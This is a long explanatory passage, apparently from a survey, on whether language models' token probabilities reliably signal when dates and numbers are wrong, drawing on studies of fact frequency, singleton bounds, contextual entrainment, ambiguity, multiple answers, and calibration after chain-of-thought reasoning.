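In one experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on text about 8,000 "celebrities", who came up more often, and 120,000 other people. The trained model gave the celebrities' details correctly and with high confidence, but its accuracy for the others was around 50%. The text gave the same kinds of facts about both groups in the same kinds of sentences, so the difference must come from how often the people appeared.

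Repeating a sentence word for word helps a model learn a fact less than stating the fact in different ways. Zucchet and colleagues note that models need enough variation in the wording to learn a fact in a form they can use elsewhere. The dates also need to agree, because a model that learns two conflicting dates will split its probability between them, however often each appears.

For real text, the best evidence comes from OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted how often names and concepts appear in that data, then wrote multiple-choice questions about the most frequent ones and an equal number that appear exactly once. Random guessing would get 25% right.

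| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy, frequent | Accuracy, appears once | Probability, frequent | Probability, appears once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The probabilities in the table are length-normalised. In all three models, both accuracy and probability are higher for the frequent names. But the probabilities can't be compared between models. The 13-billion-parameter model answers 88% of the questions about frequent names correctly with an average probability of 0.32, while the smallest model has a probability of 0.42 on questions it gets right little more than half the time. The models are post-trained and the questions cover facts of all kinds, so the figures may not apply to years.

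Size matters too, as the accuracy columns suggest. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics were broad fields with millions of publications and others had fewer than 50. A program checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each reference and gave it a score of up to 1. For the 16 models in the main analysis, the average score followed the formula

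quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The Greek letters α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. P and S explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and 74% to 94% within single model families. When Smith and colleagues fitted a straight line instead, ten times as many publications added about 0.08 to the score.

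They think a model stores many facts in overlapping form, so the facts interfere with one another. Frequent repetition gives a fact a stronger signal, and a larger model has less interference. They say this account fits the data but don't claim it is the only one. S is an indirect measure because it counts publications in a catalogue, not passages in the training text. The study measured whether the references were right but didn't measure the probabilities the models gave them.

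### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

Frequency matters most for facts that follow no pattern, which Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. In their formal version, each question has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, independently of all other questions. Birthdays are close to this. Someone who has learned to add can work out a new sum, but knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out Adam Kalai's. Anyone who doesn't know it has to guess among 365 dates, only one of which is right.

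DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in answer to this question. If the model had assigned any one date a probability of 0.9, three independent draws would have produced three different dates less than 3% of the time, assuming the app drew from the model's unaltered probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues ask how often a base model must make such errors, even if its training text contains none. They start with a simpler task, using the model to sort a mixture of statements, half with true birthdays and half with invented ones. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. They prove that the model's error rate in writing birthdays is at least twice its error rate in sorting them, minus a small term and a term for miscalibration. If the birthdays never appeared in training, the model can't sort them much better than chance and gets about half wrong, so its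 error rate in writing them must be close to 100%.

The singleton rate estimates how often birthdays of this kind come up. A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the total number of mentions. Suppose a small collection of text mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so the rate is 20%, even though two of the three birthdays are singletons.

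The singleton rate estimates the chance that the next mention will be about someone new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one of the ten mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that the person it concerned doesn't appear in the other nine. In that case, the removed mention would have been about someone new to a reader who had seen only those nine.

If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, then, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In full, the bound is

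error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the number of wrong answers per question, N is the number of training examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the second and third terms are each about 0.005, so a singleton rate of 0.20 implies an error rate of at least 0.19 − δ. With only a million examples, the third term alone is 0.12 and the bound becomes much weaker. Kalai and colleagues also show that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

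In this result, the singletons stand in for people who never appear in the training text. The result does not imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong, and a model may well remember something it has read once. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the models correctly answered 54% to 68% of the questions about such names, well above chance, though a multiple-choice question also lets a model rule out unlikely options.

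A badly calibrated model can escape the bound because its δ is large. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but the phrase appears far more often in its output than in the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard such errors as inevitable only for base models, whose training keeps δ small.

The bound is also only a minimum. Kalai and Vempala point out that it gives no reason to expect a model to invent references to books and articles, because most publications are mentioned more than once, yet models still do. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which agrees with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall references better.

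### Testing the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying the singleton rate. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item in a list from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record named an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

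That is half the rise one might expect from the birthday example. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. But it does mean that the number of singletons can't give a precise error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied widely between models and types of data, and treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect.

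They then fine-tuned four language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies that included birth dates. Again, the models produced fewer false statements when fewer of the facts were singletons. This is weaker evidence about the first stage of training in a large model, because these models were small and old and learned the biographies in fine-tuning.

Miao and Kearns deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This made the smaller T5 model overconfident about those facts and cut its rate of false statements by roughly 40%, while its accuracy when asked for a specific fact stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased the number of false statements, but early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Where the method worked, the models made fewer false statements but their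 probabilities were less accurate, a tradeoff the bound permits.

### False answers with low probabilities

A false date therefore doesn't by itself mean that the token probability was wrong. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the year, each date gets 1/365, or 0.27%. Software that has to print an answer will still print one of these dates, and it will almost certainly be wrong. The 0.27% score correctly reflects this, but a reader who sees only the date can be misled.

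Suppose a model answers 1,000 birthday questions. It gives 800 of its answers a probability of 0.99, and 792 of those are right. It has no information about the other 200, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.0027 and gets perhaps one right by luck. About 21% of the answers are false, but the average confidence and the accuracy are both 79%, the ECE is almost zero and the AUROC is about 0.98. Discarding the low-probability answers would leave 800 dates, eight of them wrong.

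Errors like those eight, which had a probability of 0.99, should count against the method only if there are more of them than that probability implies.

### People who never appeared in training

The 1,000 questions are based on the assumption that a model spreads its probability widely when it lacks a fact. Researchers can test this with synthetic biographies, because they can invent people and keep them out of the training data. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 such people.

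A model with no information about a person does best by giving each possible birth date or employer a probability equal to its general frequency. The average penalty for doing so is the no-knowledge baseline. For 200 equally common birth years, it is −ln(1/200), or 5.30. If the model instead puts half its probability on one year without evidence and spreads the rest evenly over the other 199, its penalty is much lower in one case out of 200 and slightly higher in all the others, so the average rises to 5.96. An average penalty above the baseline therefore means that the model is more confident than it should be.

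Zucchet and colleagues found that the penalty for unseen people rose above the baseline at about the time the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data. Before then, the model had not learned any facts that could make it overconfident about people it hadn't seen.

However, the model was less confident about unseen people than about those it had learned. Its most probable answer had a lower probability on average, and the distribution was more spread out. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that such errors can be detected to some extent. The scores are poorly calibrated, but their ranking is still partly right. A score of 0.5 for an unseen person's birthday is far too high, but it may still be lower than the scores for people the model has learned about.

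Training doesn't remove this overconfidence, although the calibration argument predicts that it would. One plausible reason is that the model saw the same fixed group of people throughout training, so it was never penalised for its guesses about strangers, whereas new names appear on the web all the time. But when Zucchet and colleagues added people gradually during training, the results did not change significantly. They also suggest that a model may store facts under representations of names, with unfamiliar names lying close to familiar ones. If so, training a model of the same size on more people should make strangers harder for it to recognise, which they left for others to test.

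The evidence from real text is somewhat more encouraging. When Ye and colleagues asked OLMo 2 about events after its release, its score dropped along with its accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 0.57 to 0.63 on facts from its training data and 0.25 to 0.28 on the later events, while its accuracy fell from between 70% and 76% to about 33%. The comparison exaggerates the drop in accuracy, because Ye and colleagues removed every question about later events that any of their three models had answered correctly without multiple-choice options. Also, unlike a question about an unknown person's birthday, a question about the news often contains clues that its subject is recent.

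### Years that are common in any text

A model tends to give higher probability to years that appear often in text, whatever the question is. People write about recent years far more than about the 1630s, and they write "1900" more than "1903". This difference in frequency can also affect how the tokenizer splits years. Hanna and colleagues note that GPT-2 has single tokens for years in the twentieth century and for multiples of 100, because they are so frequent, while it splits less common years in two.

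van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted phrases of the form "In 2008" in OLMo 2's training data. The most frequent year was 2008 in the main stage of training and 2010 in a shorter second stage. They then asked the base models, in ten different ways, what year it was. The most common year did not simply win. Three of the four base models gave 2015 or 2016 on average, and the fourth gave 2011, with answers that varied widely between prompts. The probability of the chosen year was only about 4% to 6%.

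Fine-tuning on instructions changed this. The most frequent year in the fine-tuning data was 2023, and afterwards the models answered 2023 every time, with an average probability of 60% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger. To test whether the years in the data caused this, van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every number from 1000 to 9999 in the fine-tuning data and repeated the fine-tuning. The model then gave the current year as 2223.

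They also fine-tuned a model on data from which they had removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more. It gave 2021 with a probability of 19%, compared with 6% before fine-tuning. The model became about three times as confident even though the fine-tuning data contained no years.

For an obscure event, a modest peak may mostly reflect how often people write that year, apart from any preference for particular digits. One rough check is to put an invented name into the same sentence. Suppose a model gives 2008 a probability of 0.05 as the founding year of a little-known company, and 0.04 for a company that doesn't exist. Most of the 0.05 is then unrelated to the company. The comparison should use the probability of the whole year, since OLMo 2 splits "2008" into "200" and "8".

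## When spread-out probabilities do not show ignorance

A model may give a date or quantity a low probability because the fact is rare, but also because the question has two right answers or the sentence could just as well continue with a place name. If a model gives its year a probability of 0.3, the other 0.7 went to other text, which the list of alternatives often shows. After the user adds up the probabilities of different ways of writing the same number, the remaining alternatives suggest a cause.

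| Other likely continuations | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One or two specific rival numbers | Disagreeing records | Look up each number, then ask for the figure from a named source or year |
| Numbers that fit another reading of the question | Vague question | Add the missing detail and ask again |
| Numbers that are also right | Several correct answers | Narrow the question until only one answer is right |
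| A month, a place or a name | Choice between claims | Compare the year only with other years |
| Possible outcomes of a random event | Real chance | Work out the chance separately |
| Many nearby numbers, even after these checks | Missing knowledge | Repeat the sentence with an invented name |

Several causes can spread out the probabilities at once. Most of the checks also change the scoring context, so only a large shift in probability is useful evidence.

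### Disagreeing records

Websites give two different heights for Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. An official survey in 2016, using GPS equipment accurate to within centimetres, measured it at 1,611 metres, replacing the older figure of 1,622. More than eight years later, some government websites and the top of Google's results still gave the older figure. A blog post from early 2025, *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, used the mountain to test how models handle such conflicts. The models it tested are now old, but the case is unusually well documented.

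The blogger gave a version of GPT-3.5 the words "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". The model produced "1" and a comma as separate tokens, then gave probabilities of 75.29% to "611", 23.68% to "622" and 0.13% to "613" for the next token. Together, 1,611 and 1,622 metres had about 99% of the probability, and both are recorded heights for the mountain. A model that had no information about the mountain would be very unlikely to favour exactly these two.

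The split does show one kind of ignorance, since the model's probabilities don't settle which height is right. But we can't read the 75% as the chance that 1,611 is right, because the split presumably reflects how often each figure appears in the training text.

GPT-4o, a newer model, gave "611" a probability of 99.3% and "622" 0.7%, leaving about 0.001% for everything else. The blogger also asked it the question 500 times at temperature 1. It answered 1,611 in 494 cases and 1,622 in the other six, roughly as the probabilities imply.

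Then the blogger put an irrelevant sentence before the question: "There is $1,622 in my bank account." The probability of "622" rose from 0.7% to 67.9%, and that of "611", the correct token, fell from 99.3% to 32.1%. The odds in favour of the correct height went from about 142:1 to about 0.47:1, a 300-fold drop. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, the answer would have gone from always right to always wrong. ChatGPT, given the same prompt, answered 1,622 metres and added that the height matched the bank balance perfectly.

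A likely explanation is that a token becomes more probable simply because it has already appeared in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect contextual entrainment and reports it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. It occurred even with a single random word, such as "Promotion" placed before a question about the colour of mangoes. The increase could be 10-fold to 100-fold, and it largely disappeared when the researchers switched off 3% to 10% of the attention heads. They did not test GPT-4o, but its probability for "622" rose 97-fold, which is within their range. Plain copying may also have contributed, because the prompt contained "1", a comma and "622" in that order, and the model had just written "1" and a comma.

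An effect of this size usually does no harm, because most irrelevant tokens start with a probability near zero. If a number has a probability of 0.001%, multiplying its odds by 300 raises that to only 0.3%. The outdated height could become the most likely answer because it already had a probability of 0.7%. The blogger similarly argues that a balance of $100,000 would not have led the model to answer that a mountain was 100,000 metres high.

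To test whether a model has also learned a suspected rival figure, the user can put that figure in an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, then repeat the test with an invented figure of similar size. If the suspected rival becomes the most probable answer but the invented figure's probability barely changes, the model has probably learned both its original answer and the rival.

The bank balance did not mislead Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote that a newer survey had replaced the figure of 1,622. But when the blogger asked for a table of the Australian states with their areas and highest elevations, it and several other models gave 1,622 for Queensland. So a model can still write a figure that it has learned is out of date. LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia that a language model writes from memory, gives 1,622 metres in its article *Mount Bartle Frere* and 1,611 in another.

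### Vague questions

Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 an unfinished sentence about a war that began in 1732, without saying which war. Even a historian who knew the date of every war could do little better than spread the probability over the following years, as the model did. Giving a high probability to one year, such as 1739, would have been a mistake. On average, the year just after the start year was only 6 percentage points more probable than the year just before it, so even the sharp jump there did not put much probability on any one year.

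To find out whether a spread comes from an ambiguous question or from the model's ignorance, we can add the missing detail. After "The War of the Austrian Succession lasted from the year 1740 to the year 17", the only correct continuation is "48". If the probability is now concentrated on "48", the ambiguity caused the earlier spread. Probability that is still spread out shows the model's ignorance of when the war ended.

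Vagueness is harder to notice in everyday questions. The First World War ended in 1918 if "ended" refers to the fighting, and in 1919 if it refers to the peace treaty with Germany. Paris has about two million inhabitants within the city limits and more than ten million in the metropolitan area. A model that divides its probability between two such answers may have learned both correctly.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) recommends detecting vagueness by listing a question's possible readings instead of comparing the model's answers, because answers vary both when a question is vague and when the model lacks knowledge. For Paris, the user would list the readings (city or metropolitan area, and which year) and could then ask about each one. Sharp peaks on different numbers would show that the original probabilities were spread out because the question was vague.

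However, a vague question does not always produce spread-out probabilities. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions each of 539 questions. One version had a single correct answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. For this last, vague version, a model got credit only if it asked for clarification. The researchers then tested how well various confidence scores identified which responses to discard, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal.

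Averaged over five models, the sequence probability scored 0.58 on the clear questions alone and 0.44 when the vague ones were mixed in. The drop suggests that models often gave a fairly high probability to an answer to a vague question, since reliably low probabilities would have made these bad responses easy to discard. A single tall peak therefore doesn't prove that the question was clear.

### Several correct answers

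London hosted the Summer Olympics in 1908, 1948 and 2012. Suppose someone asks a model to name a year when London hosted the Games, and it gives 2012 a probability of 0.45, 1948 a probability of 0.30 and 1908 a probability of 0.22. All three years are correct, so the chance of a correct answer is 0.97. But the score for "2012" is only 0.45, and a model that splits its probability between one correct year and several wrong ones could give the correct year the same score.

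Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured this effect with 12,000 questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. Many had a form such as "Name one person who received this award between these two years", which let them change the number of correct answers by changing the years. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, they found:

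| Correct answers | Accuracy | Average score from token probabilities | Average agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 77.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 76.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 73.0% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 71.0% | 35.9% |

As the number of correct answers grew, the model was right more often, but both confidence scores fell. The token score was too high throughout, so its fall brought it closer to the accuracy. But mixing the four groups of questions made the token score worse at ranking correct responses above wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.81 on questions with one correct answer and 0.74 on all four groups together, because correct responses to questions with many answers had lower scores than some wrong responses to questions with one.

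The effect was stronger in larger models. As the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, agreement between repeated answers fell by 15 percentage points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues think the larger model knows more of the correct answers and so alternates among more of them. If so, a wider spread can indicate more knowledge when a question has several correct answers.

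To fix this, they ask the model repeatedly and add up the probabilities of the responses. On the mixed questions, this sum had an AUROC of 0.77, slightly better than the best of the 15 existing methods they tested (0.75). On questions with one correct answer, it did about as well as the leading methods.

For a date or a quantity, adding up the probabilities of all the likely answers can be misleading, because those answers may contradict each other. GPT-3.5 gives two heights for Mount Bartle Frere whose probabilities add up to 99%, although at most one height can be right. The sum estimates the chance that the model's answer is acceptable only if the user already knows that all the answers included are acceptable.

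If the user doesn't know this, narrowing the question is safer. If the question asks for a year after 2000 in which London hosted the Summer Olympics, only 2012 is correct. A model that has learned all three years London hosted should then put nearly all its probability on 2012.

### Choice between claims

In running text, a model must also choose what to mention next. Suppose it has written "France and Sweden signed the treaty in" and might continue with a year, a month or a place. The following probabilities are for whole words and are invented:

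| Next word | Probability | Relation to "1631" |
|---|---|---|
| Bärwalde | 0.35 | Different claim |
| 1631 | 0.30 | Same claim, same meaning |
| January | 0.14 | Different claim |
| 1632 | 0.06 | Same type of claim, contradicts it |
| 1630 | 0.04 | Same type of claim, contradicts it |
| Jan. | 0.04 | Different claim |
| February | 0.02 | Different claim |
| Everything else | 0.05 | Ignored here |

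The model gives 1631 a probability of only 0.30, mostly because it might name the place or the month first, which would not make the year less likely to be right. The 0.10 it gives to 1630 and 1632 reflects uncertainty about the year.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed a score that isolates this doubt. Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, is the probability of the chosen meaning, given the type of claim:

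CCP = (total probability of words with the same meaning) / (total probability of words that make the same type of claim)

For 1631 this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.75. If the model had written "January" instead, the calculation would count "Jan." as the same meaning and "February" as a rival, and would exclude the years. The score would be (0.14 + 0.04) / (0.14 + 0.04 + 0.02) = 0.90. The same distribution therefore gives a separate confidence score for each claim the model might make.

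To sort the alternatives automatically, Fadeeva and colleagues replaced the word the model wrote with each of the ten most likely words. They then used a small language model to classify whether the new text implied the original, contradicted it or did neither. An alternative that implies the original has the same meaning, one that contradicts it is a competing answer, and one that does neither belongs to a different claim. In one example, this procedure correctly identified that "Norway" was not competing with the years in the list. When the answer is a year, a simple rule that keeps only four-digit numbers would probably be enough.

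The score for a complete claim is the product of the CCPs of its words, with words such as "the" and "in" counted as 1. Because the method works with whole words, a model that splits years into several tokens has to generate the rest of each candidate year before the CCP can be calculated. If years have very little of the probability at that position in the text, say 1%, the ratio depends on a few tiny numbers and is not very reliable.

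Fadeeva and colleagues had several models write biographies of 100 famous people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. When an automatic fact-checker judged the claims, CCP had an AUROC of 0.66 for the model Vicuna 13B, compared with 0.60 for the plain product of word probabilities. On 100 claims checked by hand, the figures were 0.78 and 0.67. The advantage was smaller for GPT-3.5 (0.58 against 0.54), for which OpenAI returned only five alternatives per position. It was very small for GPT-4 in Arabic (0.56 against 0.55), where few claims were false.

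One error CCP flagged was in a biography that gave the wrong date of death for Marie Stopes, a campaigner for birth control. She died on 2 October 1958, not 20 October. CCP expresses its result as an uncertainty (1 minus the product), which was 0.82 for this claim.

These results concern how well CCP ranks claims. Fadeeva and colleagues did not examine whether claims with a CCP of 0.75 are right 75% of the time. CCP also does not help when records disagree. For GPT-3.5's answer about the height of Mount Bartle Frere, CCP would be 0.7529 / (0.7529 + 0.2368 + 0.0013) = 0.76, practically the same as the plain probability, because all three alternatives are heights.

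A user who cannot see the alternative tokens can reword the sentence so that only a year fits, for example "The year in which France and Sweden signed the treaty was". Niu and colleagues saw a large effect from similar guidance. Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but they changed to words such as "Spanish" when a sentence about the main language of Russia came first. The model evidently had the fact already, but the first prompt had not made clear what kind of statement should follow.

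### Real chance

Sometimes a spread is correct because the outcome itself is uncertain. If a bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles and someone takes one without looking, the chance of red is 99/197, or about 50.25%. A model that divided its probability almost evenly between the two colours would not be missing any knowledge.

When an outcome is random, models seldom give probabilities that match the true chances. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a sentence about a marble from a bag of mixed colours, stopping just before the marble's colour. The model put 99.7% on "red". They tested 12 post-trained models on thousands of such problems, including some that asked for a number drawn at random from a short interval. On the marble problems, always giving the more common colour a probability of 70% came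 closer to the true chances than any of the models did.

Post-training seems to cause much of this. The base models gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30% to 54%, since the sentence could continue in other ways. Post-training raised this total considerably but also concentrated the probability on one option. The entropy of the distributions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell to roughly half the correct value.

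GPT-4o-mini also did not always favour the more likely colour. When the problem mentioned purple before white, it chose purple regardless of how many marbles there were of each colour. When white came first, it nearly always chose the more numerous colour.

Newer models did no better in *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up by Kensho, the research company where Lovering works. Kensho tested each of several models on 10,000 new problems. GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, always favoured the more numerous colour, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always chose the first colour.

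In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) used prompts that described familiar situations without stating the probabilities. They asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to roll a six-sided die, and both answered "4" every time. GPT-4.1 gave "4" an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair, compared with a true chance of 0.167.

Another prompt asked for a month and day. GPT-4.1 gave the date it chose an average probability of 0.36 over five responses. When the prompt explicitly asked for a random choice, the average fell to 0.028, still about ten times the 0.0027 that each day would have if all were equally likely. DeepSeek's figure was about 0.6 with both prompts. No date was more correct than another, so none of these figures can be read as the chance that an answer is right.

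All the responses were valid outcomes, and both models could give the correct probabilities in conversation, so missing knowledge does not explain the errors. A user who wants the chance of a random event should therefore calculate it or ask the model for it in words.

### One distribution, several purposes

Wagner and Abend attribute many of these mismatches to people using one set of token probabilities for three purposes, each of which has different ideal probabilities. A completion distribution should show how text tends to continue, a response distribution should favour the best answer to a question, and an event distribution should show how likely events are in the world.

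Their main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands on heads 60% of the time:

| Task | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| Continue a faithful report by someone who saw the toss | "Heads" with a probability of 0.6 |
| Guess the result of a toss that nobody has seen | "Heads" with a probability of 1 |
| State the chance of heads | "60%" |

In the second row, as with Mark Bils's birth date, always giving the most likely answer maximizes accuracy. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads at random in 60% of cases is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

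A small change to the prompt can change the task. After the bare fragment "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows such words in text. If the prompt instead quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided it is the most frequent continuation. Wagner and Abend conclude that a gap between the two results does not indicate a defect in the model.

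The same reasoning applies to Mount Bartle Frere. If a quarter of the relevant web pages give the outdated height of 1,622 metres, a model that imitates those pages should write that figure a quarter of the time, while a model that answers questions should never write it, as long as it has better evidence for 1,611. A user can't determine how reliable the height is from either probability.

When guessing the colour of a marble, GPT-5.2 used the best strategy, since always choosing the more numerous colour gives the highest accuracy. Lovering and colleagues count this as a failure because they assume that token probabilities should match the chances described in the text. They had a stronger reason to expect a match from the post-trained models, which they explicitly prompted to follow the numbers. Aiming for accuracy can't explain why GPT-4o-mini chose purple when white marbles were more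 numerous. The three purposes explain the overconfident but sensible guesses, while the rest come from a bias towards certain words and positions.

Wagner and Abend's objection to using token probabilities as confidence scores depends on this distinction. They argue that only a probability the model states in words has the right purpose, though such statements have biases of their own. But their argument is about an ideal model, and real post-trained models do not put all their probability on one answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a post-trained Llama model's token score on questions with a single correct answer was almost 30 percentage points too high on average, but it still ranked the answers far better than chance.

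## When a wrong number has a high probability

Even a calibrated model is wrong about 1% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 0.99. A poorly calibrated model can be wrong much more often at the same probability. The list of alternatives doesn't help identify these errors, because the other numbers have almost no probability.

### Mistakes earlier in the response

Suppose someone asks a model in December 2026 how many years ago the Berlin Wall fell. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. After "The current year is", it gives "2024" a probability of 0.6 and "2026" a probability of 0.4. If the software draws "2024", the model only has to subtract 1989, and it may give the answer "35" a probability of 0.99, although the correct answer is 37.

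The 0.99 takes the year 2024 for granted, because the scoring context now includes the model's own reasoning. The probability of the answer given only the question is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer after that reasoning)

If the model almost never answers "35" after "2026", this comes to 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59. That is still too high for a wrong answer, but it would make a user double-check the answer.

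Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give a similar example in which a model has to name the current British head of state. The model answers "Queen Elizabeth" if its reasoning puts the year at 2021 and "King Charles" if it puts the year at 2024. They call the year a forking token, meaning a token where writing a likely alternative instead would lead to a very different outcome.

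To find forking tokens, researchers first have the model write one response, always taking the most likely token. At each position in that response, they then substitute each of the likely alternatives and have the model finish the text many times from there. A language model extracts the final answer from every completion. Weighting these answers by their probabilities gives a distribution of final answers for each position, and a sudden change in the distribution from one position to the next marks a forking token.

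Bigelow and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. In one case the model had to name an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token of the response, where nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara. Someone who looked only at the end of the response would have seen a wrong name with a high probability and no sign that the correct name had been more likely earlier.

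Some forks occurred at a space, a punctuation mark or a choice between "that" and "who", so a user can't expect to find them all by checking the years and names in the reasoning. The full search would also need 6,000 completions for a response of 100 tokens, with two alternatives at each position and 30 completions for each. It takes much less computation to cut the reasoning just before a suspicious step, such as a statement of the current year, and have the model continue from there a few dozen times. If the final number changes often, its original score was too high.

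### Scores for the final number and for the whole response

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured how informative a final number's score is after a chain of thought. They gave five open models 1,319 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, 400 from the harder GSMHard and 300 from SVAMP. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then gave the final number after a marker.

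They compared the average token probability of the final number with the average over the whole response, including the reasoning. They also computed the geometric mean, or length-normalised probability. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of these scores.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Final number, average | Whole response, average | Whole response, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
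| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| | GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| | SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.170 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.092 |
| | GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.597 |
| | SVAMP | 82.0% | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| | GSMHard | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 |
| | SVAMP | 72.8% | 0.244 | 0.164 | 0.127 |
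| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| | GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| | SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| | GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.256 |
| | SVAMP | 94.3% | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.025 |

For both Qwen models, the ECE of the final number is almost equal to the share of wrong answers. Qwen3 4B got 29.9% of the GSMHard problems wrong, and its ECE was 0.298. The two match when every final number has a score close to 1, whether right or wrong. The largest gap in any bin was 0.299, which also suggests that nearly all the answers fell into the top bin.

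In one sample response, Llama 3.1 8B is asked how many more cups of sugar than salt a baker needs. It writes "Difference = 8 - 7 = 1" and then repeats the 1 as its final answer. Because the number is already in the text, a high probability for the repeated 1 mostly shows that the model can copy, as with the second mention of 1631 in the passage about the Thirty Years' War.

The average over the whole response had a lower ECE than the final number in all 15 rows, and the geometric mean did in 13. Ma and colleagues followed the running average through the responses of Llama 3.1 8B to GSM8K. At first it was the same for responses that ended in right and wrong answers, since many of them open with similar phrases. Later it tended to rise in responses that ended in a right answer and fall in the others. The difference came from many small gaps rather than from any single token. On GSMHard, the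 geometric mean did better than the ordinary average for all five models. It reacts more strongly to a few improbable tokens, so its better result may mean that an occasional improbable step is a sign of a mistake.

The earlier advice to score only the number's own tokens applies when a model answers directly, because its uncertainty about a year then shows up in the probabilities of the year's tokens. After a chain of thought, much of the uncertainty has already appeared in the reasoning, and the probabilities of the final tokens don't reflect it.

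Whole-response scores were still far from reliable on hard problems. Llama 3.2 3B solved only about a quarter of GSMHard, and its best whole-response score had an ECE of 0.597. Ma and colleagues tried three further remedies:

- They asked the model whether its answer was true or false and read the probability of "True". On GSMHard, this reduced the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.622 to 0.333, but for Qwen3 4B only from 0.298 to 0.285.
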